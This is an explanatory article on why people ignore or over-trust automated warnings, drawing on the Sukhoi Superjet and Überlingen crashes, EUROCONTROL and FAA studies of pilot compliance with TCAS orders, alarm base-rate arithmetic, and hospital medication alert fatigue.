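# When people do not follow machine advice: the assumption of compliance and how it fails in deployed systems

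## Compliance, trust and what a designer assumes

Many automated systems can only give warnings or recommendations, so they help only if people follow them. On 9 May 2012, during a demonstration flight over West Java, the terrain-warning system of a Sukhoi Superjet sounded an instruction to pull up because a mountain lay ahead. The captain switched the system off, suggesting that its database was wrong, and 38 seconds after the first warning the aircraft hit a ridge, killing all 45 people aboard. The system had been working properly, as Lacagnina reports in *Circle of Confusion* (2013), and simulations indicated that the crew might have avoided the crash by reacting as late as 24 seconds after the first warning.

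Whoever fits a warning system to an aircraft expects the crew to obey it. The *compliance assumption* is the general form of that expectation: the designer's premise, stated or not, that people will do what the system directs. In numbers, it sets the *adherence rate*, the probability that a person follows a given recommendation, at one. A detector that catches 99% of hazards then prevents 99% of accidents, provided the recommended action works. If people follow only half of its warnings, the same detector prevents about half, and a perfect detector would add just half a percentage point. (The best-known accident of this kind is probably the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where one crew descended against their collision-avoidance system's order to climb.)

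An automated system has a *human in the loop* when a person must act on what it proposes, approve it or be able to stop it. Designers often count that person as a safeguard. Cranor was less confident in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), and advised designers of secure computer systems to keep people out of the loop wherever possible. Early antivirus programs, for example, asked the user what to do about every virus. Later ones quarantined the file by default, so they no longer depended on the user's decision.

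Some tasks still need a person, often because they depend on context that engineers cannot easily encode. For these tasks, Cranor breaks the assumption of compliance into several smaller ones. The person has to notice the warning, attend to it for long enough, understand it, know what to do about it, and be willing and able to do it. On the Superjet, the co-pilot got stuck at an early step and asked "What is that?" The captain seems to have understood the warning but not believed it. He had been lead test pilot during the certification of the warning system, which fits Cranor's remark that experts may be more prone than novices to second-guess a warning and wrongly judge the danger small.

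### Four outcomes

Ignoring a machine's advice is a failure only when the advice is right. Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or ignore it, which gives four cases.

| | The person follows it | The person ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The system works as its designer intended | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | The person catches the machine's error |

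*Under-reliance* is ignoring or overriding correct advice, and *over-reliance* is following wrong advice. An *override* is a person's decision to set aside the machine's recommendation and do something else. It counts as under-reliance only if the advice was correct. An override may well be right when the person has *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the machine lacks. For example, a driver can see that the bridge on the recommended route is closed. A manager can therefore learn very little from an override rate alone, because it doesn't separate mistaken overrides from correct ones.

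Over-reliance on automation has also led to accidents. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using that checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one.

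Getting people to comply more is therefore an incomplete remedy. Training or pressure that makes people follow advice more often improves results when the advice is right and worsens them when it is wrong, unless it also helps people tell the two cases apart.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

The standard vocabulary for these failures dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people work with automation. By *use* they meant an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* was their word for over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* was neglect or under-use, and they thought false alarms commonly caused it, often because designers trade false alarms against missed hazards without considering how rare the hazard is. (Disuse overlaps with under-reliance, though a person can also leave a system running and ignore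 one correct warning from it.)

Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, *abuse*, describes designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. They held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Assuming that operators will follow a machine's advice seems a fairly clear example of abuse, and on this view some of what accident reports attribute to human error began in the design.

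Lee and See treat trust as central to the problem. They define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. A designer therefore cannot conclude that people distrust a system just because they ignore it.

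Safety depends on whether a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities, a match Lee and See call *calibration*. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. Matching on average is not enough. For example, a system might be right 99% of the time by day and 51% of the time at night, while a user always expects it to be right 75% of the time. If the system is used equally often by day and at night, the user's trust matches its average accuracy but is too low by day and too high at night.

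Lee and See use two further terms for what is missing here. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability; it is poor when large changes in the machine's capability produce only small changes in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run. *Calibrated trust* in the full sense rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, which requires both resolution and specificity.

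General warnings against complacency may not help operators much. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability was constant. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. Lee and See put more weight on information about what the automation does, how it works and why it was built, because trust based on only one of these can be volatile.

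Psychologists later asked similar questions about statistical forecasts. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described *algorithm aversion*: people who have seen an algorithm err tend to discount or avoid its advice, even when, as Jovchevski and colleagues stress, it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because aversion set in after people had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while most of the participants who showed appreciation had not seen it make any.

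### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm guides people even when it is silent, because silence implies that nothing is wrong and they can carry on. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, refraining from precautions while it is silent. Compliance in this sense is narrower than doing whatever a machine directs. Experiments in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already suggested this distinction. People in those experiments made less than optimal use of warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid.

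The distinction matters because a single detector can deserve very different amounts of trust in its two states. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 case in 1,000. A detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. That sounds like a good detector. Over 100,000 cases it produces these counts:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
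| **No hazard** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,094 alarms, 99 are true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same figure directly:

P(hazard | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

Only about one in 51 of this detector's alarms (1.9%) is true, while its silence is wrong about once in 95,000 cases. A user therefore has much better reason to trust its silence than its alarms.

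Even a detector that missed no hazards would raise the share of true alarms only from 1.94% to 1.96%, because the false alarms come from the very large number of safe cases. To make half the alarms true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. It assumes a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from real intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a third of its alarms would be false at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when one went off. He knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security officers tolerate, so he relied on research in settings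 such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings, because collisions are rare.

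Someone who has stopped responding to the detector in the table is right to ignore its alarms 4,995 times out of 5,094, or 98% of the time. The other 99 alarms signal the real hazards the detector was installed to catch, and they sound the same as the false ones. It is reasonable to believe that any given alarm is probably false, even when the hazard turns out to be real, but that doesn't make the alarm safe to ignore. An alarm still raises the chance of a hazard nineteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%, and whether that calls for action depends on the burden of responding and the harm the hazard would do.

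People also treat too many warnings as ignorable. A *nuisance alert* is a warning that is false, or true but of no practical use to the person who receives it. Cranor argued that frequent, intrusive warnings about minor hazards may lead people to ignore similar-looking warnings about severe ones. People can also disbelieve a warning without having experienced false alarms. Lacagnina mentions no earlier false alarms in the Superjet's case, but when the warning came, the captain had a recent, mistaken reason to think it was wrong. While the aircraft was pointing towards the sea, he had shown a guest in the cockpit the terrain display, which probably showed only flat ground, and had remarked that terrain was no problem at that moment.

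### When ignoring advice is rational

Ignoring all warnings might be sensible if heeding them takes effort and most of them are false. Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that it is sensible to ignore much computer-security advice. Security experts had often blamed laziness when users chose weak passwords or dismissed warnings, but Herley thought the users had weighed the effort against the benefit better than the experts had.

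His test is short. Let H be the harm that a victim suffers, and let Δp be the amount by which following the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim. The advice does more good than harm only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Any daily precaution that takes longer wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley then used real figures, putting American losses to phishing (fraudulent messages and sites that trick people into giving up passwords) at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes of attention a year. In his view, much security advice does less damage than the attacks only because people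 don't follow it.

Herley was most critical of certificate warnings, which a browser displays when it cannot confirm a website's identity. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. The example is weaker than it looks, because Herley also observes that fraudulent sites do without certificates to avoid triggering the warning. If so, nearly all the warnings are false alarms partly because they deter fraudulent sites from using bad certificates, and counting only the users saved when a warning appears leaves out that benefit.

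The more general reply accepts Herley's inequality but applies it to a more serious harm. If a hazard kills one person in a million each year, and each victim loses forty years of life, or about 350,000 hours, the expected loss is 21 minutes per person per year. That is more than three times the loss in Herley's example, even though the event is ten thousand times rarer. Preventing a death can therefore justify a precaution that would take far too much time if the harm were only ten lost hours.

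Herley can answer that the adviser should then produce the numbers. He told Dark Reading, in *End users buck security advice for economic reasons*, that when experts tell people not to drive after six beers, "we have data on this", and that no comparable data supported password advice. That demand on advisers seems right, but it is harder to reconcile with his suggestion that the crowd's behaviour reveals the true risk. Users learn from what usually happens to them and to people they know, which is a decent guide to frequent small harms but close to useless for rare large ones. A thousand people exposed to a one-in-a-million yearly hazard would wait, on average, a thousand years to see it once.

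Whether to obey a warning also depends on how much obeying it takes, which in a cockpit is often little. Climbing away from high ground takes a few minutes and some fuel. Even if the Superjet's captain had given the warning only a 1.9% chance of being true, the figure for an alarm in the table above, ignoring it would have meant an expected loss of nearly 0.9 lives among the 45 people aboard.

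## Pilots and collision-avoidance orders

Airliners carry a second warning system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which orders pilots to climb, descend or level off if another aircraft comes too close. Obeying usually disrupts the flight very little, typically taking the aircraft 300 to 500 ft from its assigned altitude. Yet radar recordings from Europe and the United States suggest that crews follow only a little over half of these orders, and that crews in Europe follow only about a third of those to climb or descend.

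### From traffic alert to order

A TCAS unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, closing speed and altitude. From these it estimates the time left until each aircraft is closest. For example, two aircraft closing at 900 knots are 12 nautical miles apart 48 seconds before they would meet.

According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a crew above 20,000 ft gets a traffic alert when the remaining time drops below 48 seconds. They hear "Traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but they should not manoeuvre yet, because the traffic display is too imprecise and the other crew would not know which way they were going. At 35 seconds, if the two aircraft still look likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, which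 is the order. A voice calls "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", and coloured arcs on an instrument show which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. The standard climb or descent is 1,500 ft/min.

To choose a direction, the software projects both a climb and a descent to the moment of closest approach. It generally picks the one that leaves more room between the aircraft, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude where possible. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange their choices over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address switches.

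For these projections, TCAS assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. That changes the vertical speed by about 483 ft/min every second, so an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 ft/min, or 8.1 seconds including the pilot's reaction time. If it then holds that rate until the 35 seconds are up, it will have moved about 710 ft vertically. Because 1,500 ft/min is 25 ft per second, each extra second of delay reduces the separation by 25 ft.

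TCAS reassesses the encounter every second. If the first order isn't working, the unit can strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min or reverse its direction. If there is already enough room, the unit can weaken the order, usually to an instruction to level off.

A pilot who responds slowly to an order loses some separation, but one who manoeuvres in the opposite direction can also cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre. The FAA lists the assumption that crews would not do this among those behind the system. This assumption of compliance failed twice in eighteen months.

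### Two crews that followed the controller

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing away from Tokyo towards a DC-10 of the same airline, which was cruising at 37,000 ft. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the flight numbers and told the 747 instead. Just after the 747 began to descend, its TCAS ordered a climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instruction. The DC-10 was also descending, on an order from its own TCAS. The crews could see each other, and at the last moment the 747 dived beneath the DC-10, passing about 135 metres from it. The dive seriously injured nine people on the 747, but all 677 people aboard the two aircraft survived.

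On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 60 passengers, most of them schoolchildren, from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was crossing its path, also at 36,000 ft. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic, moving between two radar displays ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

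BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the final minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent |
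| 34 | | Crew switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the order and discussed it. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot at the controls then pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped steepening. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

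Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision on its own. Both aircraft started at 36,000 ft and lost about 1,100 ft before they collided. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 ft below it. The Tupolev's crew would therefore have been safer ignoring both the controller and TCAS than obeying the controller.

The Tupolev's crew can hardly be called disobedient, because their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. When the two conflicted, the manual favored the controller, whose instruction was the wrong one to follow. The TCAS manufacturer's guide also called the system a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to put TCAS first. According to the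 FAA, the investigators concluded that both crews were following procedures as their companies had taught them.

The controller could not see that TCAS had issued any orders. The Boeing's crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision, while he was busy at the other display. Some of the people who introduced TCAS had expected that controllers would hardly notice it, because an order would move an aircraft only a few hundred feet.

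Japanese investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets flying rules, to make clear that crews should always comply with a TCAS order. The BFU asked for the same in October 2002. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. A crew that receives a TCAS order should now follow it even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, and tell the controller when they have time.

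The rule still leaves crews some discretion. American guidance lets them decline an order if they believe following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear. The international pilots' association IFALPA is stricter. According to FlightGlobal, it advised pilots to always follow an order, partly because the aircraft they can see may not be the one on the display. The Boeing was somewhere off to the left when the Tupolev's navigator said it was going to pass beneath them.

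### What European radar recordings show

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, later measured how often crews comply. *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The analysis included 1,176 first orders that lasted at least 8 seconds, because crews may not have time to respond to shorter ones. The first set of results covers 1,032 of these orders. It excludes the other 144, which only required crews to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include the limits.

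The best-known figure from this work is that crews followed only 38% of orders. It comes from an early magazine summary, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, and from press coverage of the study's first edition. That edition counted 1,184 orders, and the authors later removed some duplicates and corrected minor errors. The figure is still 38% in edition 2.2 (2022), but that edition also reports a second measure of compliance.

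| Test | 8 seconds after the order | 12 seconds after the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Method A:** has the aircraft reached the required vertical speed? | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| **Method B:** has it changed its vertical speed as much as a standard response allows? | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The 38% figure is therefore the lowest of four results. It is also the least fair to pilots, because Method A does not account for what the aircraft was doing when the order came.

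Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft/min when TCAS orders a climb at 1,500 ft/min. Both methods allow a tolerance of 300 ft/min for imprecise radar data, so Method A requires a climb of 1,200 ft/min after 8 seconds. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes spends 5 seconds reacting and has 3 seconds left to accelerate, which gives a vertical speed of

−1,000 + 3 × 482.61 ≈ 448 ft/min

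This pilot has done everything right and still fails. Method B takes what the standard pilot could have achieved and subtracts the tolerance:

−1,000 + 3 × 482.61 − 300 ≈ 148 ft/min

The crew passes if the aircraft is climbing faster than 148 ft/min, but a climb above 2,200 ft/min counts as excessive. If the aircraft has not reached 148 ft/min but has slowed its descent to less than 700 ft/min, Method B records a weak response. After 12 seconds the standard pilot has had time to reach the full rate, so both methods require 1,200 ft/min, which is one reason their results nearly agree by then.

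(The 55.0% covers 894 orders, apparently because it includes only the level-off orders that lasted 16 seconds or more. A fuller breakdown elsewhere in the study has 561 crews following out of 1,029, or 54.5%, so the omission hardly matters.)

The choice of method matters even more for the most alarming result in the early summary, that a third of crews did the opposite of what TCAS ordered. The figure is 34% under Method A and 1% under Method B. Most of the difference comes from orders to level off. Aircraft receiving these orders were often climbing or descending fast, at more than 2,100 ft/min on average in the cases examined. A standard pilot climbing at 2,100 ft/min would still be climbing at about 650 ft/min after 8 seconds, so Method A can record a crew that is levelling off correctly as flying the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski suspected that Method A overcounts opposite responses,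 but they wanted data from aircraft recorders to confirm this.

By Method B's figures, very few crews defied TCAS. Besides those that complied, 31% responded in the right direction but too weakly and 4% responded too strongly, so about 90% moved the right way. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen might have been classed as weak responders. They switched off the autopilot 2 seconds after the order and took another 12 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 ft/min. If the descent rate rose evenly, they were descending at about 750 ft/min 8 seconds after the order, too slowly to count as compliance under either method.

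Compliance was much lower for orders to climb or descend, which require crews to start a new manoeuvre rather than just end an existing one. Even under Method B, crews had followed only 85 of 270 such orders (31%) after 8 seconds, and 63 crews (23%) had not measurably responded. Crews in level flight complied least. Of the 38 that received an order to climb or descend, 2 followed it and 24 showed no response.

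The study's suggestion that crews comply better when an order continues the aircraft's current direction holds only for climb orders. Of the aircraft told to climb, 40% of those already climbing complied, compared with 25% of those descending. Of the aircraft told to descend, 37% of those already descending complied, compared with 43% of those climbing. These percentages may overstate how many crews reacted, because an aircraft already moving the right way at close to the required rate can count as compliant without its pilot doing anything.

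Some crews also had trouble when TCAS changed its order. By Method A, crews correctly followed only 9 of the 29 second orders to climb or descend, including those that reversed the first order. TCAS gives these second orders when the first manoeuvre is not working and little time is left.

The study did not look into why crews failed to comply, but its data weaken two common explanations. By Method A, crews followed only 14% of climb orders above 29,000 ft, about the same as the 16% between 3,000 and 10,000 ft, which is evidence against the idea that pilots ignore orders at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Orders are also rare, which makes it less likely that repeated false alarms wear pilots down. The magazine summary put the rate at one order per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. Lack of practice seems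 at least as likely a cause as weariness, although pilots may also pick up a low opinion of the system from colleagues or from the more frequent traffic alerts.

Airline crews followed orders more often than other crews, at 59% under Method B compared with 40% for business aircraft crews. Compliance did not differ clearly between Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

The study has limited evidence on how non-compliance affects separation. Among encounters where the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically, the 2 crews that followed a climb order passed an average of 625 ft above or below the other aircraft. The 17 that did not respond averaged 297 ft, and one of them passed with 24 ft of vertical separation. For descend orders, the averages were 393 ft for the 5 crews that followed and 250 ft for the 9 that did not respond. As expected, average separation was greater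 when crews followed the orders, but the samples are tiny, and nobody knows how close these aircraft would have come without TCAS.

### What predicts whether a crew complies

An average compliance rate can also mislead, because crews comply far more often in some situations than in others. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) studied 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first order was to climb or descend. It counted a crew as complying if the aircraft reached 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds. Only 56% of crews passed this test, even though it is much easier than either European method. Because the tests differ, the American and European percentages are not comparable. An earlier American study found 41% compliance with climb orders and 59% with descend orders.

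Londner and Moss wanted to predict the response in each encounter. A Bayesian network represents variables as points and draws arrows between those that are directly related. Software searched for the pattern of arrows that best fitted the recordings, within limits that kept the network simple. In the network they chose, five variables pointed directly to the pilot's response:

- whether the order reverses the aircraft's current vertical direction
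- whether the two aircraft are approaching parallel runways
- whether the order is to climb or to descend
- how far apart the aircraft are horizontally
- how fast the aircraft is already climbing or descending

Once these five are known, the network's other variables, such as the type of aircraft or airspace, add nothing to the prediction. Reversals and parallel approaches have the strongest influence.

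| Situation | Crews that complied |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Not approaching parallel runways | 62% |
| Approaching parallel runways | 45% |
| Order reverses the vertical direction, no parallel approach | 47% |
| Order reverses the vertical direction, parallel approach | 7% |

The 7% figure is less alarming in context. Aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways are close together on purpose, TCAS tends to alert unnecessarily there, and the pilots can often see each other. Obeying an order to climb would also mean abandoning the landing. These pilots have good information that TCAS lacks and a real reason not to comply, so many of them are probably right to continue.

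Away from parallel runways, crews complied with 58% of climb orders and 69% of descend orders. Part of the effect of reversals may come from the compliance test itself, since an aircraft already climbing at 400 ft/min passes the test for a climb order even if the pilot does nothing.

Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters to see how much these differences matter. They measured the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. (A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.) They compared four assumptions about pilots:

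1. Every crew complies.
2. Every crew has the same 86% chance of complying.
3. Crews have a 66% chance of complying with a first order to climb or descend, and always comply in other encounters.
4. As in the third, but the chance for each climb or descend encounter comes from the network.

The estimated risk rose at every step, even across the last three assumptions, which have similar average compliance but differ in which encounters crews do not comply. In the simulation, crews tended to be less likely to comply in the most dangerous encounters.

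Using average compliance can underestimate collisions when crews comply less often in the more dangerous encounters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two kinds of encounter are equally common. Without TCAS, the first would cause 10 collisions and the second 2, and following the order always prevents a collision. Crews comply 40% of the time in the first kind and 92% in the second, or 66% on average. A designer who uses the average expects 0.34 × 12 ≈ 4.1 collisions, but the true number is 0.60 × 10 + 0.08 × 2 ≈ 6.2, about 50% more.

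The simulation probably still overestimates how well TCAS works in one respect. It assumes perfect compliance whenever the first order is something other than a climb or descent, but the European recordings show that crews often respond weakly to level-off orders too. On the other hand, the network was trained on everyday encounters, most of them fairly safe, and the simulation applied it to dangerous ones. A pilot who can see an aircraft heading straight at them may respond more readily than the network predicts.

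### Why ignoring an order is often harmless

Most TCAS orders go to aircraft that would not have collided anyway. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of orders came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 ft of altitude, and 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. They therefore warn that non-compliance does not necessarily compromise safety.

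Europe has a similar problem with orders to level off, which made up 65% of the orders in the EUROCONTROL study. In a typical case, one aircraft is climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 ft below another. The pilot intends to stop there, but TCAS does not take this into account. Because the aircraft are closing fast, it orders the pilot to level off early. If the pilot ignores the order and levels off at the assigned altitude, the aircraft stay 1,000 ft apart. Air traffic experts commonly believe that many pilots do this.

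This explains why crews can ignore so many orders with so few collisions, but it is a weaker excuse for any particular crew. The pilot of the climbing aircraft knows when it will level off, but cannot be sure that the other aircraft will hold its altitude or that the controller has assigned the right altitudes. TCAS exists for when someone has made such a mistake. As with the Superjet's terrain warning, complying disrupts a flight so little that it is worthwhile even if the order is very probably unnecessary.

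The argument for ignoring orders is stronger on parallel approaches, where complying is more disruptive and the crew can often see that it is unnecessary. Even there, ignoring a climb order and carrying on as before is much safer than descending against it, because carrying on at least does not counteract the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

### Designing for crews that may not comply

Engineers have responded in three main ways: by having TCAS check whether the crew is complying, by planning from the start for pilots who respond slowly, and by letting the autopilot carry out the order.

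Version 7.1 of TCAS, which European rules now require, takes the first approach. The version aboard the aircraft at Überlingen could already reverse an order, but it handled some cases badly, especially when two aircraft moved in the same direction and stayed close in altitude. Version 7.1 monitors whether the aircraft is responding correctly. If one crew is flying against its order and both aircraft have TCAS, the units can swap the two orders. At Überlingen, that would have meant telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which the Tupolev's crew was already doing.

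This is a clever way of dealing with disobedience, but it requires the crew that obeyed to quickly reverse a manoeuvre they were told to make a few seconds earlier. Crews in the European recordings responded poorly to changed orders, which is a reason not to count on them doing so.

Version 7.1 also replaced the call "adjust vertical speed" with "Level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old call by increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Even a pilot who was willing to comply could make this mistake by misunderstanding the call.

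ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, allows for a range of pilot responses instead of assuming that the pilot responds on time. Standards bodies approved the version for airliners in 2018. Its developers model an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities. A computer calculates in advance the expected penalty for each order in each situation, with a near collision penalized far more heavily than an unnecessary alert. In flight, the unit looks up the order with the lowest expected penalty.

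Suppose a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of starting in any given second. The average delay is still 5 seconds, as in TCAS, but 40% of pilots will not have started after 5 seconds and 11% will not have started after 12. Under this assumption, an order that works only if the pilot responds on time looks worse than one that leaves some margin. But allowing for slow pilots can mean giving orders earlier, when the need for them is less clear, and unnecessary orders may give crews more reason to doubt the system.

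Londner and Moss point out that earlier pilot models, including those with a random delay, treated every encounter alike. A more specific model could change which order is best to issue. For example, a descent might give more separation if the pilot complied perfectly, but a climb could still be safer if pilots were more likely to follow it.

Airbus has gone furthest in removing the need for the pilot to respond. Since 2009, starting with the A380, it has offered a function that lets the autopilot follow the order. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft starts the manoeuvre itself and the crew monitors it. If the pilot is flying by hand, the instruments show how to follow the order. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and do something else, but if the pilot does nothing, the autopilot now obeys the order, much as later antivirus programs quarantined a file without asking.

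Automatic compliance should help most with slow and weak responses, which were the most common failures in the European study. It would not necessarily have saved the Tupolev, whose crew had decided to follow the controller and could have overridden an autopilot too. It also removes some protection against a wrong order. For example, TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so a faulty report could send the autopilot the wrong way before the crew had worked out what was happening. The benefit seems to outweigh this risk, because crews often fail to follow correct orders and have only seconds to identify a wrong one. The EUROCONTROL results cannot show whether it does, because they do not separate aircraft with the automatic function from those without it.

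Airbus has also tried to prevent some of the orders with a function that slows the climb or descent after a traffic alert if the aircraft is close to its assigned altitude. TCAS is then less likely to order an early level-off. Controllers can also help prevent these orders. FlightGlobal reported that their international association advised against telling pilots to hold a high climb or descent rate all the way to the assigned altitude unless necessary.

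None of these measures helps an aircraft whose TCAS cannot give orders. In two weeks of recordings covering 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 that spent at least five minutes above 10,000 ft in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no orders. They thought most of these crews had selected the wrong mode by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the display still shows nearby traffic. Another 1,715 flights had no working TCAS.

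## Hospital staff and medication warnings

Hospital staff get warnings all day, whereas an airline pilot may go years without a collision-avoidance order. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, PSNet, cites a study in which primary care clinicians treating American veterans received more than 100 alerts a day. Doctors override most medication warnings, often rightly, because most of these warnings call for no change. But this habit has also let through errors that the software had correctly flagged.

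### From order to override

A doctor who prescribes by computer enters the drug, dose, unit and frequency. The software then typically runs three checks. It compares the dose with the usual limits for the patient's age, weight and sometimes kidney function. It checks the patient's recorded allergies for the drug and chemically related drugs. It also checks the new drug against each drug the patient already takes, using a table of known interactions.

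The number of drug pairs grows quickly. A patient on 12 drugs has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and a thirteenth drug adds 12 more. The table usually grades each interaction by severity, but often doesn't account for whether the dose is low or someone is already monitoring the patient's blood.

If a check fails, a warning appears on the screen. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, often by clicking a reason such as "will monitor". Unless it is cancelled, the order then goes to a pharmacist, who may also see a warning. An override takes a few seconds, while following the advice may mean rethinking the treatment.

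### The 2013 overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare immune disorder went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He usually took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, but the hospital gave him 38½ tablets at once. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, interviewed everyone involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

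The error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. The doctor's original order had been in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. As Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the system kept the last unit used, so when she typed 160 it recorded 160 mg per kilogram, or one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed.

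The software warned her about the dose, and she dismissed the warning. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. The pharmacist also dismissed a warning. Wachter told Lean Blog, in *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), that the pharmacist was sharing a space the size of a camper van with three colleagues while alerts kept coming up on other orders.

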